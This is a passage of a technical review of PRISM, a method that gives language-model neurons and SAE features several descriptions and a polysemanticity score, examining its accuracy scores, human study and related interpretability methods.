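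The GPT-2 Small feature that probably responds to the letters "ib" illustrates both this problem and its opposite. The description that lists financial institutions, names and medical scans scored 0.58, the one that mentions "ib" scored 0.89, and the one about International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis scored 0.99. The last one scored highest presumably because texts about those two subjects will use the words "IBM" and "fibrosis". But it describes what the feature detects less accurately than the one that scored 0.89. A high AUROC shows that texts fitting the description activate the feature, but they may do so for a reason the description doesn't mention.

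On Gemma Scope, PRISM (mean) scores 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.46. Ties can't explain this result because they pull a score towards 0.5, so many of these features must have been less active on the fitting texts than on the random ones. The writer's general style can't be the whole reason, because the rival methods' descriptions of Gemma features scored between 0.58 and 0.62. Perhaps PRISM's many descriptions of products and services lead the writer to produce advertising copy, which may activate some features less than Cosmopedia's textbook prose does. Scoring Gemma features with descriptions of other Gemma features, as the researchers did for neurons in GPT-2 XL, would show whether PRISM's descriptions are better than mismatched ones.

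## What the descriptions say about how many concepts a neuron has

PRISM also gives each feature a polysemanticity score, which measures how similar its five descriptions are to one another. The embedding model that PRISM used to group the excerpts turns each description into a vector. PRISM then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

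cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of one vector × length of the other)

The score is the average over all ten pairs of the five descriptions. A low score means that the descriptions differ, so the feature counts as polysemantic. The score's name suggests the opposite, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* contains one error on this point, when it says that very similar clusters produce a low score. Its definition and results both use a low score to mean polysemantic.

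The score doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron has. Suppose two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two descriptions of unrelated concepts have a similarity of 0.3. A neuron with two unrelated concepts scores 0.54 if three of its five descriptions cover one concept and two cover the other, but 0.66 if the split is four to one. A neuron with five loosely related concepts could also score 0.54.

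### Differences between layers and models

Kopf and colleagues found no steady trend with depth, but they sampled only three layers per model and 20 features in each, so they could easily have missed one. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who group texts by what caused the activation, found an uneven pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Their transcoder features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The figure for layer 0 is low partly because hardly anything comes before that layer to tell the texts apart. Still, PRISM's Gemma features came from layers 0, 10 and 20, so it would have missed a peak around layer 7.

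The models differed more clearly. SAE features from Gemma Scope had the most similar descriptions in all three layers, which would make them the most monosemantic. Llama's neurons had consistently low similarity scores.

To help interpret low scores, Kopf and colleagues also scored sets of five random descriptions for each feature, none of them its own. These sets usually scored well below the real ones, which suggests that a feature's own descriptions tend to be related. Llama was the exception, with real scores often close to the random ones. They take this to mean that Llama's descriptions are probably more diverse than those of the other models.

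But Llama's descriptions have an average AUROC of only 0.52, close to guessing, and variety among wrong descriptions is little evidence of how many concepts a neuron responds to. If a neuron had no clear pattern, its top excerpts would look like ordinary web pages. K-means would divide them into five topics, Gemini would describe the topics, and the neuron would get a low score and look highly polysemantic. One way to distinguish such neurons from truly polysemantic ones would be to discard the descriptions that fail the accuracy test and score only the rest.

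At least one Llama neuron has varied descriptions that pass. Three descriptions of neuron 6472 in layer 30 have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.99:

- End-of-sequence tokens after descriptions of services, products or academic programs
- Locations, events or entities and their details
- Possessives or the beginnings of numbered lists

Even here, all three descriptions could have scored well because the test texts were short. PRISM pads short excerpts with filler, and end-of-sequence tokens are a common choice. That could happen if this neuron responds to the padding and the researchers padded the test texts too.

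Gemma Scope's descriptions of a feature resemble one another, but this may not mean that the feature responds to only one concept, because the descriptions' average AUROC is 0.43, worse than guessing. Five wrong descriptions can be very similar, for example if Gemini calls every group some kind of product or service. Comparing Gemma with Llama also means comparing SAE features with neurons, so the gap could come from the models, the SAEs or the labelling.

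A low score can mislead even when the descriptions are accurate. For *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), researchers applied standard polysemanticity scores to texts containing words with several meanings, such as "cell". About 57% of the activating pairs for flagged neurons shared a word form instead of showing two different concepts. The researchers caution that this is not an overall error rate, because they chose texts with ambiguous words.

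They also found that 18% to 32% of the active SAE features in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish the meanings of a word. One of these features, from the same release of SAEs that PRISM used for GPT-2 Small, did not distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". PRISM is especially vulnerable to this problem because it groups whole excerpts by topic.

### The human study

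Kopf and colleagues also paid seven PhD students and working students to judge eight features. The participants came from two academic institutions and were not involved in the project. The task took them 140 minutes on average. For each feature, they received PRISM's five groups of 20 excerpts with the activating words marked. They described each group, then rated how similar their five descriptions were on an 11-point scale that the paper reports as 0 to 1.

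People's ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's scores. People gave 0.40 to both a GPT-2 XL neuron that PRISM scored at 0.38 and a GPT-2 Small feature that PRISM scored at 0.30. They gave 0.90 and 0.80 to two Gemma Scope features with high PRISM scores. When the researchers ran PRISM's scoring on the descriptions that people had written for these two features, the results were 0.79 and 0.75. This is some evidence, though from only two features, that the excerpts for Gemma features really are alike and that Gemini isn't just repeating itself.

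Forty groups in 140 minutes is three and a half minutes per group, and a group can contain about 10,000 tokens, so participants must have skimmed, probably relying on the marked words. The instructions included a worked example that gave five rather mixed descriptions a 6 out of 10, which may have made the ratings more similar.

A more basic limitation is that participants received groups k-means had already made. The study tests whether people find those groups about as varied as PRISM does, but it can't show that the groups correspond to the neuron's real concepts. For the SAE feature that probably responds to the letters "ib", someone who reads a group of medical texts and then a group of business texts may well miss the letters and describe medicine and business, as Gemini did, then rate the two as very different.

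People can also rely on a grouping they are given. In *DECODE* (2026), participants judged SAE features using example texts and clusters of machine-written explanations. One participant couldn't find a concept in one feature's texts, so they took "careful examination of records" from a cluster, then went back to the texts and found that it didn't fit. The clusters also influenced a second participant, who read them before the texts, while a third reported little effect. A stricter test of PRISM would have people group the unsorted excerpts themselves and compare their groups with those from k-means.

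### Other ways to separate and count concepts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* calls PRISM the first framework to detect more than one activation pattern per feature. That can be true only of language models, because *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) had already used k-means to sort each neuron's activations into five groups in image models. The researchers chose five because more groups mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the average score.

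Their method groups activations by strength, so it can find a neuron that responds weakly to one thing and strongly to another. Feldhus and Kopf, who also co-wrote the PRISM paper, raise this possibility for language models and name PRISM as a method that can capture it. PRISM is not well suited to this, because it ignores activation strength when it forms groups.

*PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) splits a neuron in an image model by its circuits, the lower-layer neurons that activate it. If one set of these activates the neuron for some images and another set for others, PURE treats the neuron as two. This gets closer to the cause of the neuron's activity than grouping by topic does. SPICE, by Lee and colleagues, sets the number of groups automatically. Because it avoids rules that depend on a network's architecture, it can compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks, an older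 design for images, with polysemanticity in transformers, which language models also use.

In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar infer the number of clusters from the data with a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that doesn't fix that number in advance. Their index combines the number of clusters with how little they overlap, so two distant concepts give a higher value than two that nearly coincide.

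Gupta and Kumar also tested the index against known answers, which nobody has done for PRISM's score. In an artificial benchmark, its ranking of neurons had a correlation of 0.755 with the correct ranking, better than seven alternatives. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where mathematical analysis supplies an independent answer, the correlation fell to 0.255, which is clearly better than chance but too weak to trust for any single neuron. They also report that language models are about 0.8 standard deviations more polysemantic than vision models across six architectures.

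PRISM could more easily borrow an idea from *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). This method first tests whether an image neuron's activating patches form clusters at all, by comparing them with randomized data that has no cluster structure. It uses similar comparisons to test how well the clusters match known classes and distinct concepts, then multiplies the three results. PRISM's random baseline compares finished descriptions, so it can't detect when k-means has split texts with no real clusters into five groups.

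The count also depends on what is treated as one concept. Liu and colleagues discuss a Llama neuron that Transluce's method describes as responding to certain US cities, often ones with universities. Their own method, NeuronScope, gives it three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for some institution or event, and any populated place in the world. These look like one concept described more or less broadly, since the broadest description includes the other two. *CoE* (2025) reduces some of this redundancy in image models by using a language model to merge labels with the same meaning, such as "barrier" and "fence". In one network, merging removed an average of 3.5 candidate meanings per concept.

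### What PRISM is useful for

PRISM's most practical use is probably to challenge labels that make a neuron look simpler than it is. The slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* call this problem an "illusion of monosemanticity". A good score for a single label doesn't rule it out. *DUNE* reports a Gemma neuron with an interpretability score of 0.93 that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Someone who read only one label for that neuron could easily miss one of the two. PRISM's five descriptions would give a researcher more candidates, though each would still need testing.

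Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a measure called purity, which shows whether a feature activates mainly on texts that match its description or on unrelated ones too. A language model judges which ordinary texts match. Scoring PRISM's five descriptions together in this way would test whether they cover activations that a single description misses, which AUROC can't do.

PRISM could also help check whether each SAE feature responds to only one concept, as researchers hope. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even the best possible SAE can be polysemantic, because combining concepts in one unit can reduce the reconstruction error when those concepts often occur together. In the paper's experiment, an SAE that started out nearly monosemantic became polysemantic during training.

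*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a mixed feature in an SAE with about 4,000 units. A question about Autobots activates this feature. In an SAE with about 131,000 units, the same question activates a separate feature for the Transformers franchise. Comparing a feature with those of a larger SAE is another way to find out which concepts it mixes, without relying on a language model's summary of web pages.

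PRISM can't find every fault of this kind, because it describes one feature at a time. In *DECODE*, one SAE feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a separate feature. Each feature's explanation was accurate, and a participant noticed that the boundary between them was arbitrary only by reading the two features side by side. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also cites a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features, so a description of one SAE's features may not apply to another SAE trained on the same model.

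Kopf and colleagues also propose a use for the descriptions as a collection. They sorted the 300 descriptions from 60 GPT-2 XL neurons into 50 themes with k-means and had Gemini name each theme. The themes include "Positive Experiences", "Legal and Administrative Affairs" and "Structured Data". With many thousands of descriptions, an index like this could help someone find the neurons worth inspecting.

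At this size, the grouping into themes is mostly a demonstration. A theme has only six descriptions on average, and at least four of the 20 themes published in detail for GPT-2 XL have no name because Gemini found no concise one. The researchers also grouped descriptions for GPT-2 Small, where the theme "Taxes and Legal Obligations" includes baking instructions. They suggest that another theme, "Listeria Contamination", may link meaning with intentions such as warning the public. This reads too much into the descriptions, which mention only food recalls and contamination, because a feature can respond to texts containing warnings without representing the intention to warn.

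Later papers have cited PRISM more often than they have tested it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAE features can be polysemantic and write that it consistently outperforms earlier methods, a claim that is too strong given the Gemma Scope results. They don't compare their own descriptions with PRISM's. Liu and colleagues don't either. They wrote in January 2026 that existing studies limit each neuron to a single description, and they did not cite PRISM. Unlike PRISM, their method rewrites each description up to five times, using the description's score as feedback, which raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10.

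A direct comparison would need a shared test, because most of the variation in interpretability scores comes from choices in the labelling and scoring procedure, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). Feldhus and Kopf call for a benchmark of model components with agreed descriptions.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues see a safety risk in relying on a second language model for explanations, as PRISM does, because those explanations may be unfaithful. Their alternative, WeightLens, doesn't need a language model to write the explanation. It uses a model's weights to predict which tokens should activate a feature, then checks that they do. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The rest mostly depend on context, which WeightLens doesn't capture well.
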